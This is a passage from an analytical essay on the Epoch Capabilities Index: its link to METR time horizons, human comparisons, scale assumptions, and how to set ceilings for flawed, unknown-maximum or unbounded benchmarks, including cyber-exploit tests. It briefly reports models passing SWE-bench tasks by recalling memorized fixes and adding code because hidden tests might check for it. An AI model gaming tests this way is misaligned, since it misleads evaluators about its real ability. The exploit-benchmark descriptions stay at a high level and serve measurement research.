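This gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so a doubling takes 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points on the illustrative conversion. That is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gives for the time of the index's launch. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually. The paper's text gives the doubling time as about five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives about four.

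The line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the held-out horizons (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Of the 38 in the data set, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. The main result has a similar weakness, because the index shared about 26 models with METR's data, which left only about ten for the test. Capability and time horizon also both rose steadily over the period, and any two quantities that do so will correlate strongly.

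It is unclear whether the formula has held. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, fitted the same kind of line to Anthropic's version of the index and found an R² above 0.99 for horizons at a 50% success rate. So the logarithm of the horizon still seemed to rise in a nearly straight line with an index of this type. But the post predicted a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, while the original formula gives about 7.6 hours based on Epoch AI's score of 155.9 for that model.

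Several things could account for a gap that large. Anthropic's index uses other benchmarks, METR had revised its tasks, and the true relation may have become steeper since 2025. Direct measurement can't resolve this for the newest models, because the post predicted 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, while the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. The post therefore recommended checking its predictions for an 80% success rate, which were 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview.

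The pace of progress provides another test. If the logarithm of the horizon is a straight-line function of ECI, the two measures should speed up at the same time and by the same proportion. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. It considers these results consistent, but the first acceleration is more than twice as large as the second. Either the estimates are very rough or the number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon isn't constant.

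Because the formula is exponential, it also magnifies errors. Claude Fable 5's interval spans 6.4 points, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in the time horizon, before counting any error in the formula itself. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. For recent models, five points per doubling is best used as a rough description of the 2025 data, not as a way to convert scores to hours.

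### Putting people on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people into Ho and colleagues' framework as if they were models. It collected human scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and similar sources, sorted them into tiers of expertise, and ran the fit. For its main analysis it removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual reasoning that are easy for people but have been hard for models.

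| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores on technical and scientific tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88%, TriviaQA 80% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 22%, GSM8K 97%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81% and 70%, MMLU 90% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 80% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

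These capabilities come from a new fit in which GPT-5 is at 2.81 instead of 2.65, so they don't convert directly into ECI points, but comparing them with models shows roughly where they fall on the ECI scale. Skilled generalists came out just below Claude 3 Opus, which has an ECI of about 126, and domain experts came out level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose versions range from 143 to 146. By these estimates, the best models passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The Lab extended the trend and expected the best models to match top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

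The data can hardly support such precise dates. Epoch AI won't list a model with fewer than four scores, but most human groups have only two to four. The top-performer tier has only two, one from the best player of GeoBench, the game of locating photographs, and one from a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's 90% is for the whole MATH test, but the Lab entered it for the hardest level alone, where the score would probably have been lower. The 40% for skilled generalists on MATH came from one doctoral student in computer science. The 80% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score.

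The Lab acknowledges that sample sizes, time limits, incentives and access to tools vary widely between its sources. It also says that a model that scores at the level of a domain expert can't necessarily replace one, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work. A commenter objected that the tier names obscure this, since average people and experts are still employable. The Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and scored lower than the leading models. This result supports a claim about closed-ended test questions, which is narrower than the tier names suggest.

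When the Lab put the eight benchmarks back, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Researchers had mostly given ordinary people puzzles that are hard for models, such as ARC-AGI, where ordinary people scored 77%, and had given specialists hard science questions. The fit estimates difficulty largely from models' scores, so ordinary people got a great deal of credit for solving the puzzles. Filling in guesses for some missing scores moved most expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high.

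The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), estimates four abilities instead of one for each model and human group. The best models rank above every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles they are probably above average humans but below experts, and on long practical tasks they had just reached the level of skilled generalists in August 2026. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

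The result depended on strong assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores existed, and without further constraints repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities. The Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, so this part of the human ranking is an assumption rather than a finding. Even with that constraint, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles. People's positions on the scale depend heavily on which tests they took and on what the analyst assumes about the tests they didn't take.

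### Why Anthropic's index is a different scale

Anthropic charts values from an internal index in its system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The index uses Epoch AI's method and its values look much like ECI values, but the two aren't directly comparable, according to hugobowne's unofficial summary page on Epoch AI, because few results connect Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones. According to the same page, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

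Two indices with the same anchors agree at 130 and 150 but can differ elsewhere, because adding hundreds of benchmarks to one of them changes what its fitted capability measures. If many of the private tests involve programming, for example, a model that is strong at programming will score higher than it does on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders can't see the private tests, so they can't check how large such effects are.

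The first version also had the wrong anchor. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 in the Mythos Preview card, while Epoch AI sets the June version to 130. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would have stretched the 15.7-point gap between the two models to 20 points and made every gap on the scale 27% larger. A model at 160 would have appeared at nearly 163.

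Stretching the scale uniformly like this multiplies the pace before and after a bend in the trend by the same amount, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The wrong anchor therefore doesn't undermine Anthropic's estimate that its trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The choice of private benchmarks might undermine it, because their effect on the scale may not be uniform.

### Are equal steps really equal?

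Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the equation, linear means that a ten-point rise adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts.

Critics doubt that this makes the steps equal in any wider sense. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a proper scale would work like degrees Celsius, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the model's assumptions determine the size of a step, and going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

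Epoch AI acknowledges that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and gives the time horizon as an example. At five ECI points per doubling, a five-point gain might raise the time horizon from 1 hour to 2, and a later five-point gain might raise it from 16 hours to 32, adding sixteen times as many hours. Neither ECI nor the time horizon is the correct unit, and economic value or danger could follow a different curve from both.

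Epoch AI does defend comparing slopes. It says that a pace of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but that a change from 7 to 14 points a year shows that progress has sped up. Slopes should be compared only within one index, because Epoch AI rescales its domain indices to match the general one.

This defence works against any change of zero or unit, but not against a nonlinear change of scale. At the steady pace that Ho and colleagues found, a frontier would move from 2.10 to 2.65 to 3.20 in two years. If each capability C is relabelled as exp(C), the models keep their order, and the predicted scores stay the same as long as every benchmark's curve is adjusted to match. But the frontier now goes from 8.2 to 14.2 to 24.5, so progress appears to accelerate, with a gain 73% larger in the second year than in the first.

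Only the assumption that scores follow the same S-shape everywhere on the original scale rules out the second labelling. The evidence for that shape is modest, because a straight line with cut-offs fitted Ho and colleagues' data just as well. Benchmarks with shallow slopes, such as WeirdML, help somewhat, because their curves span enough of the scale that a strong bend in it would visibly distort them. Steep benchmarks help less, because each covers so little of the scale that a different slope could account for most of the bend.

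A sudden change of pace is better evidence of a real change than a gradual one, because a smooth relabelling of the scale can turn a straight trend into a gentle curve but can't put a sharp corner in it. But with only a few record-setting models a year, a corner and a curve can be hard to tell apart. METR's horizons help because they measure time instead of fitted capability. They began rising faster in 2024, which makes it less likely that the ECI's acceleration came only from the way the scale was built, though it doesn't confirm that the acceleration was as large as 90%.

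## Setting a ceiling when a perfect score is out of reach or the maximum is unknown

Raw benchmark scores often don't run from 0% for no ability to 100% for perfect ability, so an analyst first has to stretch them to fill that range:

p = (s − f) / (c − f)

Here s is the raw score, f the floor, c the ceiling, and p the rescaled score used in the capability equation. On a four-option test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a model that scores 60% has gained 35 of the 70 available points, so p is 50%. As Ho and colleagues point out, the benchmark's difficulty is then the capability at which a model scores halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which may not mean answering half the questions correctly.

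The formula is exact if models never earn points on faulty questions. Suppose a share e of the questions is faulty and a model answers a share P of the sound ones correctly. With no floor, its raw score is (1 − e)P. Dividing by the ceiling, 1 − e, gives P, however hard the faulty questions would have been without their faults. Problems arise when models earn points on faulty questions, or when nobody knows how many questions are faulty.

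### Ceilings found by audit

Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath in the spring of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the resulting update corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and removed another 5 and 7. That makes 128 faulty problems out of 300 and 19 out of 50. Epoch AI uses error rates of 43% and 40% for the old version, which give ceilings of 57% and 60%. (Nineteen out of 50 is 38%, but Epoch AI normally scores models on only 48 of the 50 problems and publishes the other two.)

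A model that solved 23 of the 48 problems on the original Tier 4 scored 48%. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 60% raises its score to 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%, and its log-odds from −0.08 to 1.39. This moves the model's estimated capability from just below the benchmark's difficulty to well above it. With corrected ceilings, Gemini 3 Pro's score rises from 19% to 32% on Tier 4 and from 38% to 67% on Tiers 1–3.

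The ceiling can affect which models appear in the index, because Epoch AI rescales scores before applying its rule that a model needs four scores between 10% and 90%. On the old Tiers 1–3, a raw score of 6% counts towards the four because it rescales to 10.5%, but a raw score of 52% doesn't because it rescales to 91%.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and by June the figure had risen again. GPT-5's 27% on the main tiers would be a different share of the highest achievable score under each of these estimates.

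| Estimate | Share of faulty problems | Ceiling | GPT-5's 27% after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 7% | 93% | 29% |
| May 2026 | about a third | about 67% | about 40% |
| June 2026 (Tiers 1–3) | 43% | 57% | 47% |

Correcting the problems is better than rescaling because it raises the ceiling itself, but the old scores then have to be updated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two Tier 4 problems that were found to be faulty in January 2026. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI re-marked the saved answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other, the question was wrong. Epoch AI gave the corrected question only to models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. One problem out of 48 is worth 2.1 points of raw score, or 3.5 points after rescaling.

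The June update changed about two-fifths of the benchmark, and updating every old score would have required rerunning the old models. Epoch AI instead treats the corrected version as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. It uses the old version, with its lowered ceiling, only for models that have no score on the corrected one.

SWE-bench Verified shows that an error rate is easy to misread. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and solves the task only if the fix passes all of them. After the best score rose only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress.

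OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some tests were too narrow, including one that called a function named get_annotation. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used a different one failed. Others were too broad, including one taken from a code change that fixed three bugs, only one of which was covered in the task description.

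The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because its model found them hardest. Applying it to the whole benchmark would give a ceiling of about 41%, half of what the best models had already scored. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so the ceiling is 83.6% if the 362 unaudited tasks are sound. The leading score of 80.9% is then 97% of the ceiling, which leaves little room for improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed".

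### Why an error rate isn't quite a ceiling

Models sometimes get credit for faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, a Django task, needed a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter, and the model added it because hidden tests might check for it.

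OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt a GPT-5.2 chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns per task, to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced original fixes or details of task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

If faulty tasks make up a share e of a benchmark, and a model gets credit for a share q of them anyway, its real ceiling is

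c = 1 − e(1 − q)

If the 31 tasks are all among the 82 faulty ones, as their description suggests, then q is 38% for GPT-5.2 and its ceiling is 89.8% instead of 83.6%. A model that had never seen the fixes would have a lower ceiling, so no single value of c is right for both models.

A model can match a wrong answer key without having memorized it. A mathematician who writes a key may overlook a special case, and a model that overlooks the same case will give the same wrong answer. Models can also lose points for correct answers. Epoch AI misstated one of FrontierMath's public problems, so several models that correctly answered the question as printed didn't match the key.

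A ceiling set from a benchmark's error rate can be too low. The clearest example is SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which would imply a ceiling of 70%. But the best pass rate was 80.3%, or 115% of that ceiling.

Lax tests, which passed incomplete fixes, explain part of the excess. They make tasks easier to pass, so they shouldn't lower the ceiling, but they were too rare to account for all of it. Human reviewers marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken and chose lax testing as the main fault in 9.4%. The remaining 24.7% had some other main fault, which puts the ceiling at 75.3%. OpenAI's review with AI agents found 27.4% broken and 4.1% lax, which puts it at 76.7%. A model that solved every other task would still have needed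 four or five points from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Either the model worked out or remembered what those tests required, or the reviewers were too harsh.

An audit can also miss faults. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it would have missed most of the tests that accept bad fixes. The error rate from an audit is a reasonable first estimate of how far the ceiling lies below 100%, but it needs to be checked against models' scores. If any model has beaten the proposed ceiling by more than chance would explain, the ceiling is too low.

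### Benchmarks whose maximum nobody knows

In some benchmarks, nobody knows which tasks are possible. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real software vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the Linux kernel. An AI agent receives a description of a vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to build an exploit, an attack that uses the vulnerability to run unauthorized code. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a secret string, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended vulnerability.

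Some software flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains such flaws, and they have no working exploits for most tasks, so they can't tell how many of the tasks are solvable. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, which is 17% and 13% of the total, but an unknown share of the solvable tasks.

The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% of the vulnerabilities could be exploited in the way the task requires. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 tasks, which raises Mythos Preview's score to 27% and GPT-5.5's to 21%. It reports that its cyber index wasn't sensitive to this choice, as long as the ceiling was at least 50%.

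That ceiling applies only to one scoring rule and one set-up. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but many of these attacks used a different flaw from the intended one. In a few cases, the agent had concluded that the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another. If any successful attack counted, the ceiling would be higher and the two models would be almost level. The 60–70% estimate also assumes that standard security protections are off. With them on, only 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 successful attacks and 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 still worked, so a test with protections on would need its own ceiling.

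CyberGym's tasks are easier. For each of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, a model has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the vulnerability descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it set the ceiling at 95%.

Epoch AI suspects that even 95% is too high. The instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model may crash the program through another flaw and get no credit. Anthropic has reported that frontier models succeed at least 95% of the time if a crash through any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from unclear instructions, and Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated.

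### When a wrong ceiling matters

The guess for ExploitGym turns out to be harmless for now, while the one for CyberGym isn't. The reason lies in how the ceiling enters the log-odds. For a benchmark with no floor, the rescaled score is s/c, and its log-odds are

ln(s / (c − s)) = ln s − ln(c − s)

When s is small compared with c, c − s is close to c, so the log-odds are close to ln s − ln c. Changing the ceiling then shifts the log-odds of all low-scoring models by nearly the same amount. Lowering it from 100% to 65% raises them by about 0.43, and lowering it from 100% to 50% raises them by about 0.69.

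The capability equation sets the log-odds equal to α(C − D). If all the log-odds on a benchmark rise by 0.43, the fit can match them by lowering the benchmark's difficulty D by 0.43/α, without changing the models' capabilities C. An analyst who gets the ceiling wrong will therefore misjudge how hard the benchmark is but still place the models correctly.

This stops being true as scores approach the ceiling, because c − s becomes small and a modest change in c makes a large difference to it. The gap in log-odds between a lower score s₁ and a higher score s₂ is

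ln(s₂ / s₁) + ln((c − s₁) / (c − s₂))

The first term doesn't depend on the ceiling. The second does, and it grows without limit as s₂ approaches c.

| Assumed ceiling | Gap between scores of 5% and 18% | Gap between scores of 5% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.43 | 2.74 |
| 65% | 1.53 | 3.30 |
| 50% | 1.62 | 4.39 |

Between 5% and 18%, halving the ceiling widens the gap by about 14%. Between 5% and 45%, it widens the gap by 60%.

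Changing the slope could absorb some of this, since a larger α turns the same difference in capability into a larger difference in log-odds. But all the models share one slope. With a ceiling of 100%, the step from 18% to 45% is slightly smaller than the step from 5% to 18%, and with a ceiling of 50% it is 1.7 times as large. Changing the slope scales both steps by the same factor, so it can't correct both, and the remaining error ends up in the capability estimates or in the noise.

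ExploitGym's best scores are still low enough that the choice of ceiling makes little difference. The gap in log-odds between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is 0.32 with a ceiling of 100%, 0.35 with 65%, and 0.39 with 50%. If the benchmark had a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, these gaps would correspond to 3.2, 3.5 and 3.9 points. That 0.7-point spread is small for an index that draws on many other benchmarks, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the cap hardly mattered.

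The choice of ceiling will matter more as models improve. Across Epoch AI's range of 60–70% for the ceiling, the gap between a model at 5% and the leading model at 18% varies by only 0.05. If the leading model scored 45%, the gap would vary by 0.34, and if it scored 55%, by 0.93. Epoch AI's check is valid for the scores it had, but it will need repeating when the best score reaches about half of the assumed ceiling.

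CyberGym is already past that point, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 74%. If another model scored 80%, its lead would be 0.41 in log-odds with a ceiling of 95% and 0.87 with a ceiling of 85%. A ten-point error in the ceiling would therefore roughly halve or double the lead.

Setting a ceiling too low is usually worse than setting it too high. Suppose the real ceiling is 65% and a model scores 52%, so its log-odds should be 1.39. A ceiling of 80%, fifteen points too high, gives 0.62. A ceiling of 50%, fifteen points too low, turns the score into 104%, which no S-curve can produce. If the analyst then cuts it to 99.9%, the highest value in Epoch AI's Bayesian fit, the log-odds become 6.9, and that one score could make a fairly good model look extraordinary.

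The ceiling also changes how much a benchmark counts in a least-squares fit, the method Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses for its cyber index. Rescaling scores to a ceiling of 65% instead of 100% makes every error on the benchmark about 1.5 times as large. Squared errors grow by a factor of 2.4, which gives that benchmark more weight relative to the others. The Bayesian fit is less affected because it estimates each benchmark's noise from the data and can raise that estimate when the errors grow.

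Neither method's error bars include uncertainty about the ceiling. Even the Bayesian fit uses scores that Epoch AI has already rescaled, so its 90% intervals don't account for errors in the ceilings.

### Estimating a ceiling or doing without one

Asking experts is the easiest way to estimate a ceiling. Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym's tasks and knew better than most people how many could be solved. But they gave their estimate in private correspondence, and outsiders can't check how they reached it.

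Experts can set a ceiling too high or too low. The first estimate of FrontierMath's error rate made its ceiling far too high. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports the opposite mistake. In several cases, Mythos Preview got much further in attacking a V8 flaw than experienced exploit researchers had expected. In one of them, it succeeded with an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. An expert who makes this mistake about a whole benchmark will set the ceiling too low, which is the more damaging error. The safest approach is therefore to repeat the fit with a wide range of ceilings, as Epoch AI did, including some outside the experts' own range.

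**Fitting the ceiling** avoids relying on anyone's opinion. Educational testers have a version of the S-curve called the four-parameter logistic model:

expected score = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The four parameters are difficulty, slope, floor and ceiling, and all of them can be estimated from the scores. The ceiling allows for careless mistakes by able students in exams, and would allow for faulty tasks on an AI benchmark. The curve that Ho and colleagues fit has no ceiling parameter and always runs from 0% to 100%.

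Fitting a ceiling requires scores high enough to show where the curve levels off. At low scores, curves with different ceilings can be nearly identical, so the scores can't identify the ceiling and a wrong one does little harm. The table compares two benchmarks with a slope of 1 and no floor. One has a ceiling of 100% and a difficulty of 0, and the other has a ceiling of 50% and a difficulty of −0.69.

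| Model's capability | Expected score, ceiling 100% | Expected score, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 88% | 47% |

Up to a capability of −2, the two curves differ by little more than a point, far less than the usual noise in benchmark scores. If every model so far has scored below 12%, the data can't show which curve is right. A Bayesian fit could still treat the ceiling as unknown and give it a prior, such as that ExploitGym's ceiling probably lies between 60% and 70%. The estimate would come almost entirely from the prior, but the error bars would reflect the uncertainty about the ceiling.

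High scores aren't enough to locate the ceiling either. Scores on SWE-bench Verified levelled off around 80%, and a fitted curve could have put the ceiling there. But the scores would have looked the same if the remaining tasks had been sound and too hard for current models. OpenAI had to have engineers read the tasks to find out whether they were sound.

**Counting the tasks that anyone has solved** gives firmer evidence, since those tasks must be solvable. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, all the models together solved 190 tasks, including 91 that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved. When Wang and colleagues included six-hour runs for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the total rose to 239, or 27% of the benchmark.

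The 27% total is only a lower bound on the maximum score, and it depends on how much effort has gone into solving the tasks. Giving two models four more hours added 49 tasks, and Mythos Preview was still finding new solutions when time ran out. Using 27% as the ceiling would give Mythos Preview a score of 66% for its 157 successes, instead of 27%, and would widen its gap to GPT-5.5 from 0.35 to 0.64. The total also includes any marking errors. In a check of 58 successful attacks, the Claude-based judge twice accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw, and Wang and colleagues used only that judge for the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs.

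Epoch AI's check on ExploitGym covered ceilings as low as 50%, but the solved tasks show that the ceiling is at least 27%. Only the authors' judgement rules out a ceiling between 27% and 50%. Even a ceiling of 40% would have little effect, with a gap of 0.44, so their judgement would have to be badly wrong to change the result.

Epoch AI tried to extend this method by estimating how many more FrontierMath problems the models of the time would solve given unlimited attempts. One group of models had together solved 46% of the problems, but GPT-5 or ChatGPT Agent had solved all but 13 of these, which suggested that adding models would bring few new solutions. Using deliberately generous assumptions, Epoch AI set an upper limit of 70%. The audit later put the ceiling for Tiers 1–3 at 57%, so the 70% limit was valid but too loose to use for rescaling scores.

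**Keeping only tasks that somebody has shown to be solvable** guarantees a ceiling of 100%. Part of ExploitGym's Linux set comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits. All 405 tasks in Anthropic's SCONE-Bench are smart contracts (programs that control money on the Ethereum network) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

The drawback is that tasks proven solvable tend to be easier. In ExploitGym's V8 set, models did better on flaws that people had reported than on flaws that automated tools had found, probably because people tend to report the more serious ones. An index restricted to such tasks will saturate sooner. Epoch AI gives Mythos Preview 100% on SCONE-Bench, based on Anthropic's statement that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. Known solutions may also end up in training data, which is why Wang and colleagues count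 the lack of public exploits for most of their tasks as an advantage.

**Partial credit** makes a score depend less on whether the final step is possible. ExploitBench covers 41 V8 flaws that are known, or strongly suspected, to let an attacker run code. Lee and Brumley divide each attack into 16 steps in five tiers:

| Tier | Steps | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Run the flawed part of the program |
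| Triggering | 3 | Make the flaw cause a crash or other visible fault |
| Engine-level control | 4 | Read and change memory inside V8's protective sandbox |
| General control | 5 | Read and change memory outside the sandbox |
| Takeover | 2 | Redirect the program and run the attacker's own code |

Automatic tests check each step, using random values that change each round so a model can't pass by copying an old answer. In the main set-up, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. The other eight models never did, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them all zero, but partial credit separates them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached engine-level control on 16 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 13, GLM 5.1 on 3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none.

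Suppose that on 30% of the flaws no attacker could get out of the sandbox. With pass-or-fail scoring, the ceiling would be 70%. With 16 scored steps per flaw, attackers could still complete 9 steps on each of those flaws, so the ceiling would be 87%. If only the last two steps were impossible on them, the ceiling would be 96%. An analyst who wrongly assumed a ceiling of 100% would be off by 13 or 4 points with step scoring, compared with 30 points with pass-or-fail scoring.

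Epoch AI uses the average share of the 16 steps that a model reaches, and counts them all as complete once the model runs its own code. This gives each earlier step the same weight, although some take much more work. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually had engine-level control within about 40 turns but needed 110 to 200 turns to run its own code.

The first tier also adds a floor to the score. The models receive the patch that repairs the flaw, so finding the flawed code mostly requires reading, and every model reached it on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Those two steps are worth 12.5% of the score, which a model can earn without any real skill at exploitation.

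If none of these methods gives a usable ceiling, an analyst can leave the benchmark out. Epoch AI did this in June 2026 with Anthropic's results on how often its models could turn real vulnerabilities into attacks that ran their own code. The results had come out shortly before Epoch AI planned to publish, and the best possible score was unclear. Leaving them out kept a doubtful ceiling from distorting the index but also removed evidence directly relevant to what the index was meant to measure. Earlier models had rarely managed such attacks, while Mythos Preview often did, even with little information about the vulnerability. Epoch AI could mention this beside its index as further support for a large jump in ability, but it couldn't use the results to estimate the size of the jump.

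## Scores that have no upper bound

Some tests produce scores with no fixed maximum, unlike ExploitGym, where a model can solve at most 898 tasks even though nobody knows exactly how many are solvable. A model running a simulated business might earn $1,000 or $1 million, and one optimizing a program might make it 2 or 200 times faster. Time horizons can grow from minutes to months. Elo-style ratings, which come from contests between models, keep rising as long as new models beat old ones.

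Scores with no upper bound don't fit the capability equation because its S-curve only produces values between 0 and 1. A result of 1,000 dollars has no log-odds, because p / (1 − p) is negative when p is above 1. Elo ratings, like ECI values, lack a natural zero. Epoch AI left Elo-style benchmarks out of its index because the index requires scores between 0 and 1. To use unbounded results, an analyst has to convert them or change the equation.

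### Counting successes

One way to convert unbounded scores into bounded ones is to set a target for each task and count how many targets a model reaches. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains how METR does this in its time-horizon tests. To pass one task, a model has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A 29-fold speed-up counts as a failure, the same as no speed-up.

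The choice of target matters a great deal on hard tasks. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, METR sets the target at the average score of people who worked on a problem for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues note that most of the models' partial progress therefore counts as zero.

For SCONE-Bench, its smart-contract benchmark, Anthropic mainly reports how much simulated money a model steals. Epoch AI instead uses the share of contracts that the model exploits in at least one of eight attempts.

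The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a test has ten contracts, one holding $1 million and nine holding $10,000 each. A model that exploits only the large one takes 92% of the money but scores 10% on Epoch AI's measure, the share of contracts exploited. A model that exploits only the nine small ones takes 8% of the money and scores 90%. The dollar total is closer to the damage an attacker could do, while the share of contracts better shows how widely the model's skill applies.

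A job's price can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate (cited in METR, 2026). If prices don't follow difficulty, a model's earnings depend heavily on which jobs happen to pay well.

But counting successes puts a ceiling on scores again. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on SCONE-Bench, so no later model can score higher on Epoch AI's measure. A dollar total could still separate two models that exploit every contract if one drains more money from each.

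Some unbounded scores are easy to convert because they were calculated from percentages. The security company XBOW reports its web-hacking results as odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. Odds have no maximum. Epoch AI converts them back to success rates, which loses no information. For example, odds of 4 become a success rate of 80%.

### Dividing by a reference result

An analyst can also divide a model's result by a person's. If an expert earns $5,000 in a simulated business and a model earns $1,000, the model scores 0.2. This ratio is easy to understand, but a model that earns $7,500 scores 1.5, and the analyst has to cap the score at 1 or choose a stronger reference.

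The score also depends on which people provide the reference. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The same model could therefore look faster than a professional if compared with the contractors, but much slower if compared with the staff.

METR has used human costs to interpret speed-ups in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then looked for the budget at which an AI model and a person would achieve the same improvement, which it called the expenditure horizon.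 Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

The human comparison makes the result easier to interpret, but an expenditure horizon is still an amount of money with no maximum, so it would need another conversion before entering the index. The horizon also depends on the starting point. METR gave the models a version that contestants had already improved dozens of times, and the best two models gained only about 1% and 1.5%. A model that started with the 45-minute version could probably gain far more with less skill.

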